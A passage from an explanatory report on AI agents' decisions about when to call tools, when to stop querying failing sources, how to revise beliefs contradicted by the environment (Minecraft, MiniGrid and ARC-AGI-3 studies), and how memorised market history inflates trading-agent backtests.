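### How often agents make each error

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on 1,076 tasks. It first sorted tools into external and internal. A tool counts as external if it does at least one thing a language model can't do alone, such as changing something in the world, reading private or live data, or computing exactly. Tools for tasks such as translation and summarising count as internal. Three people relabelled 400 of the tools and agreed with the automatic labels about 90% of the time.

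The researchers then generated tasks from these tools. Of these tasks, 310 need external tools throughout, 398 need none, and 368 are mixed. A mixed task might ask for the capital of France, which the model can give without a tool, and today's weather there, which it has to look up.

Each of 18 models took two tests. In the first it only listed the tools that a task required. In the second it received the task and the tools and could do as it liked. If $T$ is the set of required tools and $X$ the set the agent used, then

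$$\text{overuse} = \frac{|X \setminus T|}{|X \cup T|}, \qquad \text{underuse} = \frac{|T \setminus X|}{|X \cup T|}.$$

If an agent needs only a weather service but also calls an encyclopaedia, its overuse is 1/2 and its underuse is 0. When a task needs no tool, any call gives an overuse of 1, so the average overuse on such tasks is the share of them on which the agent called a tool. The table shows seven of the models, all older than today's leading ones.

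| Model | Used a tool when none was needed | Judged a tool necessary on those tasks | Underuse when tools were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41% | 6% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 32% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59% | 63% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 86% | 55% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83% | 67% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 59% | 44% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 55% | 92% | 43% |

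Across all 18 models, overuse ranged from 41% to 86% on the tasks that needed no tool, and underuse ranged from 3% to 44% on the tasks that needed tools. For most models, overuse was much more common than underuse.

The first two columns of figures show that many agents don't act on their own judgement. GPT-5 correctly judged that no tool was needed on 94% of the tool-free tasks, but it used one anyway on about two-fifths of those. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning judged correctly on 45% of the tool-free tasks and still used a tool on almost all of those. The mismatch also led to underuse. Qwen3-235B without reasoning nearly always listed the right tools when a task required them, but on 44% of all such tasks it then failed to use them correctly. With reasoning, that figure fell to 4%.

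It is less clear that the overuse was a mistake. The instructions in the second test contained only the task, so the agent had no reason to think $c$ was above zero. If $c$ is zero, then under the look-up rule the agent should make any call that might help. The models that used tools most on the tool-free tasks also tended to do well on them. All nine models with overuse above 75% passed at least 83% of these tasks, while six of the seven with overuse below 60% passed only 59–61%. This doesn't prove that the extra calls helped, since the models differ in many other ways.

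Agents may overuse tools partly because they start out inclined to call them. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces the decision to a direction in a model's activations that works across different tools and subjects. The surrounding instructions push the model towards a call, and the content of the user's request can suppress that push.

### Training agents to search less

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make an agent's overuse of search worse. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) trained a search agent with a reward only for right answers. Searching often helped and was never penalised, so by the 50th training step the agent searched on almost every question. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence.

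A reward meant to reduce unnecessary searches has to distinguish them from the searches the agent needs. When Tang and colleagues penalised every search by a fixed amount, the agent stopped making searches it needed, its accuracy fell below that of the agent without a penalty, and training collapsed around step 250.

IKEA, a training method from 2025, does this by making the bonus for restraint depend on a right answer. For a response in the correct format with $n$ searches, up to three, the reward is

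$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.6\,(1 - n/3) & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ 0.05 & \text{if it is wrong and } n > 0, \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong and } n = 0. \end{cases}$$

A right answer earns a reward of 1.6 from memory and 1.4 after one search, while a wrong answer earns 0 from memory and 0.05 after one search. If one search gives a 90% chance of being right, the expected reward for searching is $0.9 \times 1.4 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 1.265$. Answering from memory earns more only if the model's chance of being right exceeds $1.265/1.6$, or about 79%. The reward therefore builds a version of the look-up rule into the agent, with a search penalty chosen by the developers.

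Before training, IKEA tested what the model "knows" by asking it each question several times without search. It labelled a question easy if the model answered correctly at least once, and hard otherwise. The labels aren't used in the reward, only to make half the training questions easy and half hard. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on easy questions learned to search too little and reached 43% accuracy, while one trained only on hard questions searched more than it needed to and reached 42%. Training on the mixture gave 48%.

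SAAS repeatedly checks the model's knowledge during training. For each question, the agent makes one group of attempts with search disabled and another with search enabled.

- If at least two attempts without search succeed, the question counts as known, and every search costs a penalty.
- If no attempt without search succeeds but some with search do, the question needs search. The agent pays only for searches beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer.
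- In all other cases the result is unclear, and searches are free.

The penalties apply only to fully correct answers and start once accuracy has stopped improving, so the agent first learns to search well and then to limit its searches. The labels need updating because training changes which questions the model can answer without search. In an earlier trial, the share of such questions rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Using labels fixed before training lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter SAAS model from 45.8% to 42.8%.

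The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter models. Search-R1 is an earlier agent trained with rewards for correct answers. HiPRAG is an agent whose training also penalized unnecessary searches.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKEA's | No search | 28.9% | 0 |
| IKEA's | Always one search | 39.2% | 1 |
| IKEA's | Search-R1 | 45.0% | 1.85 |
| IKEA's | IKEA | 50.1% | 0.91 |
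| SAAS's | No search | 29.1% | 0 |
| SAAS's | Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| SAAS's | HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS's | SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 |

The two sets of results are not comparable, because the questions differ and IKEA's test requires an exact match with the reference answer, while SAAS's uses GPT-4 as a judge. Within each set, the trained agent made about half as many searches as the strongest competing method. It was more accurate than that method in IKEA's results and slightly less accurate in SAAS's.

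An agent can search less on average without having learned which questions to search for. The 7-billion-parameter IKEA model did learn this to some extent, averaging about 0.7 searches on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones. But the 3-billion-parameter model searched about once on both kinds, so it seems to have learned to search once regardless of the question. SAAS still searched on 46% of the questions it could have answered from memory, compared with 100% for HiPRAG.

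Both methods have a low threshold for counting a question as known. Suppose an agent attempts a question eight times, with a 40% chance of being right each time. It will get at least two right about 89% of the time, so SAAS would usually treat the question as known and penalize searching, even though the agent is wrong more often than right. Both methods also rely on trivia questions with fixed answers and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so an agent trained this way could learn to trust its memory on facts that later change.

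### Judging a source useless and querying it anyway

Agents also have to decide when to stop searching. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a search tool that the researchers could deliberately break. The agent had up to eight actions to answer a question that required combining two facts. When the tool was broken, it returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. After each result, the researchers asked the model in a copy of the conversation whether the result was useful or useless, so that the question didn't affect the agent's own run.

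The models called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of them also recognised relevant paragraphs as useful, so they weren't rejecting everything. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped calling the tool and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the harness forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

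Zhang and colleagues tested whether the agents kept going because they expected the tool to recover. They asked the models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered at once. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. The agents may also have kept going because they didn't know their actions were limited. Telling three small models about the limit made them answer more often, but mostly on the last action. When the limit doubled from 8 to 16, they waited until the sixteenth.

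To separate stopping because of the evidence from stopping because time is short, the researchers compared decisions at the same step:

$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful}).$$

$\Delta$ is positive for an agent that stops because useless results have piled up, and zero for one that stops based only on how long it has been running. For the four open models without help, $\Delta$ was between −0.11 and −0.02. Showing the three small models a running count of useless results didn't make $\Delta$ positive. Stating a stopping rule in the prompt partly worked for two of the four open models.

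Having the harness enforce the rule worked for every model. After five useless results in a row, the agent could only answer. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success over six patterns of failure and recovery from 50% to 60%. Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly in line with the evidence, and it still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it.

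Together with the results on tool-free tasks, this suggests that better self-knowledge won't automatically lead to better decisions. When asked, a model can correctly say whether a search was useful, but choosing its next action is a separate prediction, and that judgement may have little influence on it. Developers therefore need to measure what an agent does as well as what it reports about itself.

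However, Haiku got 60% of the forced answers wrong, and the experiment gave no credit for declining to answer. Outside a test, an agent with a broken search tool should often report the failure instead of answering from memory. The limit of five was also tuned to tools that recovered after at most three failures, so it could make an agent give up too early on a tool that takes longer to recover.

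### Whether to search every time

Making agents search every time may be safer, because they judge their own knowledge poorly. It removes the most dangerous kind of underuse, in which a confident agent never checks a false belief. It is also reasonable when searches take little time and compute and mistakes would do serious harm.

In one comparison, HiPRAG made 1.22 more searches per question than SAAS and was 1.1 percentage points more accurate. If the extra searches caused the whole difference, they were worthwhile only if the time and money spent on a search were worth less than $0.011/1.22$, or about 0.9%, of the value of a right answer. That is easily true for a medical question but may not be for a trivial one, especially if the user is waiting. The 3-billion-parameter version of SAAS beat HiPRAG by 2.2 points with 40% fewer searches, so more searching doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

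Search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. On the easy questions from one of IKEA's test collections, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 52% from memory and 41% with one search. Its instructions were to rely only on the search results, which probably lowered the second score further. On hard questions from another collection, a search raised the model's score from 4% to 26%.

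A developer can avoid both extremes by applying the look-up rule to kinds of questions instead of leaving every decision to the agent. The developer tests the agent on a few hundred questions of each kind, with and without search. If the agent gets 10% of exchange rates right from memory and 95% with search, the harness should always search for exchange rates. If it gets 99% of spellings right either way, searching for them is a waste. Because the developer decides based on measured accuracy, this method works even when the agent is confidently wrong.

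## When the environment contradicts what the model learned

A lookup or a test run helps only if the agent acts on the result. Sometimes the result contradicts what the model learned in training, and the agent has to decide which to trust. The model's memory is more reliable than a web page with a typing error, but the result of a test run is more reliable if a library's developers have changed a function since the model was trained.

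### Text that contradicts memory

The simplest conflict is between a model's memory and a document in its context. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, on more than 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, supplying documents in which the answer had been altered. The models replaced their own correct answer with the false one in more than 60% of cases. They did so less often when the altered value was far from the truth, and when they had assigned a high probability to their first answer.

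Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, ran a similar test on newer models acting as agents. They used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and stopped it at 1,590 points where the agent had to choose among four actions. The model rated each action after reading a short note about its result. Some notes gave the true result. Others reversed it, so an action that would work came with the note "Nothing happens" and an impossible one with a report of success. The table shows how often the models chose the best action.

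| Note on each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| True result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Reversed result | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |
| Result imagined by the model | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |

The reversed notes misled the models only partly. Qwen3.8-27B picked an impossible action 12.4% of the time, up from 3.7% without notes. A model that relied entirely on the notes would usually have picked the impossible action, because that was the one with a report of success. The models tested were small and mid-sized open models, and the strongest commercial models may respond to such notes differently.

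The last row covers a common technique in which an agent imagines the result of each action before choosing. This did not improve single decisions, because the prediction came from the same weights as the belief it was supposed to check. Llama-3.1-8B predicted success for 86% of the actions that failed. Over whole games, however, imagining results raised Qwen3.8-27B's completion rate from 81.3% to 90.3%. A note that only repeated what the agent had already seen at each place produced two thirds of that gain. Agents evidently benefit from reminders of their own observations, but they have to act to get new evidence.

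### How many failures should change a belief

A document that contradicts the model's memory usually supplies a replacement answer, but a failed action only shows that something went wrong. The agent then has to work out whether its belief was false or the action failed by chance.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows how this should work. Suppose an agent stands at a locked red door with a red key. Its *prior*, which is what it expects before it has seen any evidence from this environment, puts the odds at 99 to 1 that the matching key opens the door. The right key fails one time in ten, perhaps because the agent is standing badly, and a wrong key always fails. A failure is therefore ten times likelier if the red key is wrong. After $n$ failures, the odds that it is right are

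$$99 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^n \text{ to } 1.$$

| Failures | Odds that the red key is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.99 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.099 to 1 | 9% |

Two failures bring a near-certain belief in the red key down to about even odds. If a blue and a green key are equally good alternatives, each then has a probability of about 25%, so the red key is still the best choice. After the third failure, the red key is at 9% and the others are at about 45% each, so the agent should switch. An agent that tries the same key three times may therefore be acting reasonably. Starting odds of 9,999 to 1 would justify two more attempts.

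The calculation assumes that each attempt fails or succeeds independently. In many games and programs, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so repeating it produces no new evidence. In those cases, the agent should change something after the first failure, such as where it stands.

The agent also has to consider the right explanation. Otherwise, it can drop a false belief without finding the true one. If the door opens only when a lamp is lit, and the agent never thinks of the lamp, failed attempts will lower its confidence in every key without leading it to the answer.

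### Correcting beliefs in Minecraft

*Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes XENON, an agent that handles both problems with ordinary software instead of leaving them to the model. Minecraft players gather materials to make tools, which they need to gather further materials. XENON uses a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to plan and a separate program, the *controller*, to move the character. The only feedback XENON receives after each step is whether the step succeeded.

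XENON stores its beliefs in a *dependency graph*. Each item is a point in the graph, and an arrow from item $u$ to item $v$ with the number $q$ means that a player needs $q$ units of $u$ to get $v$. To plan for an item, XENON follows the arrows back to raw materials. At the start, the model predicts what each item requires, and most predictions are wrong. It named the right ingredients for only 23% of items, and also got the amounts right for only 8% of items. In addition, 8% of the items in the graph did not exist in the game. An error about one item can block every item that depends on it.

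If XENON fails to get an item, it may have used the wrong action or lacked the right ingredients. It checks the action first.

- **Actions.** There are three: mine, craft and smelt. For each item, XENON counts the successes $S$ and failures $F$ of each action. It rules out an action when $F \geq S + 2$ and lets the model choose only among the rest. If an action has worked before, XENON normally reuses it without asking the model.
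- **Requirements.** Once XENON has ruled out all three actions, it concludes that the requirements are wrong and deletes them. It replaces them with the requirements of the three most similarly named items that it has already obtained, in amounts that grow with each revision. If an item still can't be obtained after several revisions, XENON treats it as possibly nonexistent and stops using it as an ingredient for anything else. In case the item is real, XENON also tries again with eight units of every material it knows.

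For an item it has never obtained, XENON must therefore fail six times, twice with each action, before it treats its guess about the ingredients as possibly wrong. When it obtains the item, it replaces that guess with the ingredients the game consumed.

The researchers moved these corrections out of the model because it handled them poorly. In Minecraft, a player crafts an iron nugget from an iron ingot, but the model's recipe called for iron ore and a crafting table. After seeing a failed attempt and the correct recipes for three similar items, it repeated the wrong recipe. When asked why its plan to mine a nugget had failed, it answered that it had no iron ore, although its inventory listed two pieces. It then chose to mine for the nugget again.

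Lee and colleagues next altered the rules of the game, using a text version with a controller that never fails. For some items, they randomly replaced one ingredient with another, and for some they changed the action from crafting to mining or smelting. Under the heaviest alteration, the number of goal items an agent could get from its prior knowledge fell from 16 to 9. The table shows the share of 67 goal items whose requirements the agent had exactly right after 3,000 steps.

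| Correction of requirements | Correction of actions | Ordinary rules | Requirements altered | Actions altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON | XENON | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| XENON | Model | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| XENON | None | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Model | XENON | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| None | XENON | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| None | None | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

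With both kinds of rule altered, XENON's accuracy was 0.97. With XENON still correcting the actions, accuracy fell to 0.29 when the model revised its own beliefs about requirements, and to 0.13 when nothing corrected them. The model's revisions of requirements therefore more than doubled the score, but left it far below XENON's. Its revisions of actions made no difference once the rules had changed. This may be because the model's belief that players craft pickaxes is much stronger than its belief about the exact ingredients.

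The model also did much better in a simpler environment. In a text game about cooking, an agent with no correction succeeded 9% of the time, an agent whose model corrected itself succeeded 75% of the time, and XENON succeeded every time. A 7-billion-parameter model from early 2025 can evidently learn from failure when there are few alternatives to try. The experiments don't show how well a leading model of late 2026 would correct itself in the altered Minecraft.

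In another test, the rules changed halfway through. XENON relearned the requirements of all seven altered items. The self-correcting agent relearned 80% when only ingredients had changed and none when actions had changed. But the researchers told the agents which items had changed, so the agents didn't have to detect the changes themselves.

Accurate documentation of the ordinary game did not remove the need for correction either. Lee and colleagues gave the agents a perfect graph of the ordinary rules and then altered the game. Agents that could not reliably correct the graph failed to get many of the items.

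An agent can correct only the beliefs it can test. In a three-dimensional version of Minecraft with a clumsy controller, XENON's accuracy fell to about 0.6. It learned nothing about items made with redstone, a mineral found deep underground, because the controller could not collect all the materials needed for XENON's attempts.

### Rules that the agent tests before using them

XENON's corrections are specific to items and recipes. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, describe a more general system, which stores rules of the form

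$$C \land A \Rightarrow Y.$$

If condition $C$ holds and the agent takes action $A$, then result $Y$ follows. For example, if the agent is holding the blue key at a locked door, using the key opens the door.

EvoBelief proposes a rule when a result differs from the model's prediction, or when the agent lacks information that would change its next action. It may keep several competing rules at once. Before testing them, it fixes which results would count for and against each rule. It then waits for a relevant event or runs an experiment. In most of the environments, a rule can guide actions only after it has held in at least two episodes and for at least two different sets of objects. If a counterexample later appears, EvoBelief narrows the rule to the cases where it still holds, suspends it or retires it.

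In most of the tests, EvoBelief does not give the model these rules. The model proposes an action from its usual knowledge, and EvoBelief's software replaces that action when a tested rule supports a better one. This prevents the agent from acting on the model's belief but does not change the belief.

Wang and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agent had 24 steps to get through a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the one that matched the door never worked. The blue key worked for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, and the agent got no notice of the change. The game had three versions, which differed in their other requirements.

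- In MG-R, the agent only had to find the right key.
- In MG-C, the box could be lifted only when the door was shut again and the agent's hands were empty.
- In MG-M, the key unlocked the door without opening it, and the agent had to operate the door a second time with empty hands.

The table gives the share of episodes solved before and after the change of key. WorldEvolver is an earlier system that stores past events and facts between episodes.

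| Version | Agent relying on its prior | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG-R | 48%, then 50% | 20%, then 27% | 83%, then 78% |
| MG-C | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 62%, then 95% |
| MG-M | 2%, then 0% | 7%, then 17% | 78%, then 82% |

EvoBelief probably did better on MG-C after the change because it had already learned the box rule and only had to relearn the key. In one run, the blue-key rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, and EvoBelief discarded the old evidence for it. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, and an experiment in episode 26 confirmed the rule for the green key.

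In one recorded MG-C episode, an agent without EvoBelief tried the matching red key three times before moving on to the other keys. The agent in the Bayesian example should also switch after three attempts. The MG-C agent opened the door with the blue key on its fourteenth step, then tried three times to lift the box while the door was still open, but never thought of closing the door. It had dropped its false belief about the key quickly enough, but it failed because it never considered the true rule about the box.

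### What the MiniGrid results leave open

Part of the gap between 0% and 95% comes from EvoBelief's memory, so the gap does not measure how strongly the model holds to its prior beliefs. The agent relying on its prior carried no learned rules from one episode to the next, so it began all 40 episodes with the same false beliefs and had 24 steps each time to overcome them. Memory alone was not enough, though, because WorldEvolver also kept records between episodes and solved nothing in MG-C.

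Removing experiments had the largest effect, reducing EvoBelief's success across MG-C and MG-M from 79.2% to 0.4%. Requiring independent confirmation of a rule before using it made almost no difference. On another set of the same games, the success rate was 69.6% with the requirement and 68.3% without it. Wang and colleagues report this as a null result and point out that MiniGrid always responds to an action in the same way, so a rule that holds once will normally hold again. Independent confirmation should matter more in environments where the same action can have different results.

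All the MiniGrid tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and the researchers designed MG-C and MG-M around steps that a model would not predict. EvoBelief's advantage was smaller in ALFWorld, which mostly works as a model would predict. When every method used GPT-5.4 and had a memory of past events, EvoBelief completed 76.9% of chores and WorldEvolver completed 72.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

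A few rules were widely useful in ALFWorld. EvoBelief learned only eight to ten, such as that an object cools only if the agent is holding it at the open fridge. The agent without this rule tried to cool a mug from across the kitchen, got the reply "Nothing happens" and never recovered. More than 80% of the decisions that relied on a rule were made in a different type of chore from the one where EvoBelief had confirmed that rule.

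### When to give up a stored rule

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent investigating an environment must keep what it learns outside its context. They also warn that researchers can mistake good prior knowledge for learning unless the researchers separate what the agent already knew from what it found out by acting. A store of tested beliefs outside the model helps with both problems, because each belief has a record of the evidence behind it. But the store needs a policy for dropping beliefs, and every such policy involves a trade-off.

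XENON drops an action once its failures outnumber its successes by two. Suppose a correct action works 90% of the time. The probability that XENON ever wrongly drops it is

$$\left(\frac{0.1}{0.9}\right)^2 \approx 1.2\%.$$

However, a long record of success makes XENON slow to change its belief about an action. If the action has worked 20 times and then stops working for good, XENON drops it only after 22 failures, unless it receives a signal that the rules have changed.

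An agent that dropped any action after two failures would react much faster. But an action that works 90% of the time has about a 61% chance of failing at least twice in 20 uses, so the agent would often discard a correct belief. Fast reactions suit environments like MiniGrid, where a correct rule never fails by accident. For noisier environments, Wang and colleagues recommend statistical tests instead of fixed counts. Another compromise would be to give recent results more weight than old ones.

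Experiments also take time and can do damage. In the MG-C and MG-M games, EvoBelief used an average of more than four of its 24 steps per episode on them. Trying a wrong key in a game is harmless, but an agent that tests its beliefs about a delete command on a live database could lose the data. Agents should run such experiments on a copy of the system, or only after a person approves them.

### Games without instructions

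The strongest models of late 2026 can learn hidden rules without a system like EvoBelief. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games by ARC Prize, a foundation that builds reasoning tests for AI. The games come with no instructions, so the player must work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human players.

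When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reports a highest score of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two newer models also scored below 1% that spring, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 records of their play. Coding agents compared the models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

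GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often mistook a new game for one they knew. GPT-5.5 thought a key-combining game was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted actions on that theory. Success could also strengthen a false belief. Opus won the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, because the layout happened to let it win anyway. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

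Scores then rose quickly. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long histories.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.4% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | Not reported |
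| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November figures for the standard setup come from two posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, which is presumably the adapted one.

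Much of the difference between the two setups comes from how well an agent retains what it has worked out. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one. OpenAI had already complained about this with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reasoning the official test discarded after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing old context roughly tripled the model's scores.

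GPT-6 Astra now does for itself part of what Lee and Wang's groups built by hand. It kept notes on rules, positions and unfinished plans in shorthand. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote a small program for one game to check its predictions against what it observed. In the adapted setup it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Small models have not caught up: Claude Haiku 5.5, the successor to the model in the MiniGrid tests, scored 2.8% in October 2026. A system that stores and tests rules may therefore still help a small model a great deal and add little to the strongest ones. However, nobody appears to have run the altered Minecraft or MiniGrid games with a model like Fable 5.2.

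### Learning a new rule and dropping an old belief

A model that does well on ARC-AGI-3 is good at learning unknown rules, but it might not be as good at dropping a false belief it learned in training.

Both tasks require the agent to predict what an action will do, notice when the prediction is wrong, think of another explanation and test it. ARC-AGI-3 also requires players to drop some false beliefs, as the mistake about Breakout shows. A model that scores close to 100% must either abandon such theories quickly or rarely form them. EvoBelief also used the same basic procedure for both tasks. Besides MiniGrid, Wang and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.4 on a simulated laboratory whose hidden physical law the model could not have known. EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 tasks at the normal level and 7 of 12 at the harder one, while the three other agents completed none.

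But the false beliefs in ARC-AGI-3 are probably much weaker. ARC Prize designed the games to exclude the cultural knowledge that models usually rely on, so a player who takes a game for Breakout is guessing from a resemblance. If the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of that guess, and each failure is ten times likelier when the guess is wrong, a single failure lowers the odds to 0.3 to 1. A belief with odds of 9,999 to 1 would take four such failures to fall to about even odds.

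The May records also suggest that a model can be better than another at one of the two skills and worse at the other. Opus 4.7 was better than GPT-5.5 at working out what an action did, but it was more likely to adopt a false theory and stick to it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including some correct ones, but often failed to settle on any. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison relies on a close reading of a few games and both models have since been overtaken.

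The situations also differ in whether the agent knows it has to investigate. A player in a game without instructions knows from the start that it has to find out the rules. An agent working with a familiar library or website has no such warning, so it may not experiment even if it is excellent at doing so.

For this reason, a high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that an agent can recover once it notices that something is wrong, but much weaker evidence that it will notice. A harness can help by having the agent write down the result it expects before each important action and comparing that with what happens, as EvoBelief does. This would catch a key that doesn't turn, but not a function that now handles missing values differently, unless the prediction includes the numbers the function should return.

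## Agents tested on past events they have read about

An agent can look up a fact it lacks or run an experiment to find it, but it can't forget a fact it shouldn't know. This is a problem when developers test agents on past events, which they do because the outcomes are already available and they can score a year of decisions in an afternoon. A model's training text often includes accounts of both the events and their outcomes. For example, a model that has read about Nvidia's huge rise in 2023 can choose to buy the shares in a test set in January 2023 without analysing the company. The resulting error, in which an agent appears to predict an outcome it remembers, is called *look-ahead bias*.

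Giving an agent only old documents doesn't stop it from using later knowledge, because the underlying model was trained on later data. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a model read company earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk. Telling the model to ignore later knowledge did not help.

### How a trading test works

Most of the evidence comes from finance, where prices record exactly what happened next. A *backtest* runs a trading strategy on past market data as though the events were happening now, and adds up what the strategy would have earned. Researchers often report the result as a *Sharpe ratio*, which compares the return with the risk:

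$$S = \frac{\bar{R} - R_f}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average return, $R_f$ is the return on a safe investment and $\sigma_R$ measures how much the returns vary. A strategy that earns 10 percentage points a year more than cash has a Sharpe ratio of 1 if $\sigma_R$ is 10 points, and 0.5 if it is 20 points. For single trades, researchers use the *basis point*, which is one hundredth of a percentage point. A gain of 30 basis points on a $10,000 trade is $30.

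Even a patchy memory of past events can raise a trading agent's returns. Suppose shares move 3% up or down after an announcement, and a model remembers the direction one time in five and guesses the rest of the time. It will be right 60% of the time and gain an average of $(0.6 - 0.4) \times 3\% = 0.6\%$, or 60 basis points, per trade before costs.

Splitting data by time, a common precaution, doesn't help if the model has read about both periods. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found that 50 of 80 trading systems reported such a split, with test data that came after the data used to build the strategy. A model's training cutoff is also often impossible to check. *LiveOption* (2026) tests eight models on market data from 2025, but four of the developers give no cutoff and one gives January 2026, so the benchmark does not treat its test period as a safeguard against memory.

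### Profits that shrink after the cutoff

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023. The agents traded shares from the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies, in two half-year periods, one in the middle of 2021 and the other in the second half of 2024. The market rose by similar amounts in both periods (13.8% and 13.4%), so a general boom or slump should not explain a difference in results. All five agents did worse in 2024, with Sharpe ratios 51–62% lower and total returns 50–72% lower.

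In a second test, Li and colleagues chose 30 important moments between January 2022 and June 2023 for each of ten shares, then changed or removed news, replaced price histories and altered financial indicators in what the agents read. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions, depending on the agent, stayed the same. The researchers also quizzed GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 on the same eighteen months, asking, for example, for Nvidia's closing price on 15 March 2022. The models averaged 85% on prices and 90% on trends. The researchers conclude that the agents were recalling history instead of trading.

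The fall in returns is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from one model and two periods. Two periods with the same overall market return can differ in which shares rose and how sharply prices swung. Half a year is also too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of years, so it is about 1.4 for each period and 2.0 for the difference between them. An agent's Sharpe ratio could easily drop from 2 to 1 with no change in skill. All five agents did worse, but they shared a model, a market and the same two periods, so their results are far from independent.

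Returns persisted after the cutoff, although the paper's introduction describes them as collapsing to a statistical zero. In a later experiment in the same paper, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025, the agent TradingAgents earned more than simply holding the asset for all six assets tested. With Nvidia shares, it made 59%, compared with 28% from holding them. Luck could explain either one good year or one bad half-year.

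The predictions could also have stayed the same because an agent nearly always recommends buying, whatever it reads. The researchers ran this test only on dates before the cutoff, so they can't compare the results with those for dates the model could not remember. The two measures also don't agree well. QuantAgent changed its predictions less often than any agent except FinMem, but had the smallest fall in its Sharpe ratio. FinCON was among the agents that changed their predictions most often, and it had the largest fall.

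In a better-controlled experiment in the paper, the researchers trained two small models on financial data from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on the first half of 2022, which the training data covered. Accuracy on that period rose from 52% to 72% and from 55% to 77%, while accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. Memorised outcomes can therefore look like skill, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall in GPT-4o's returns came from memory.

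### The same decision with and without a name

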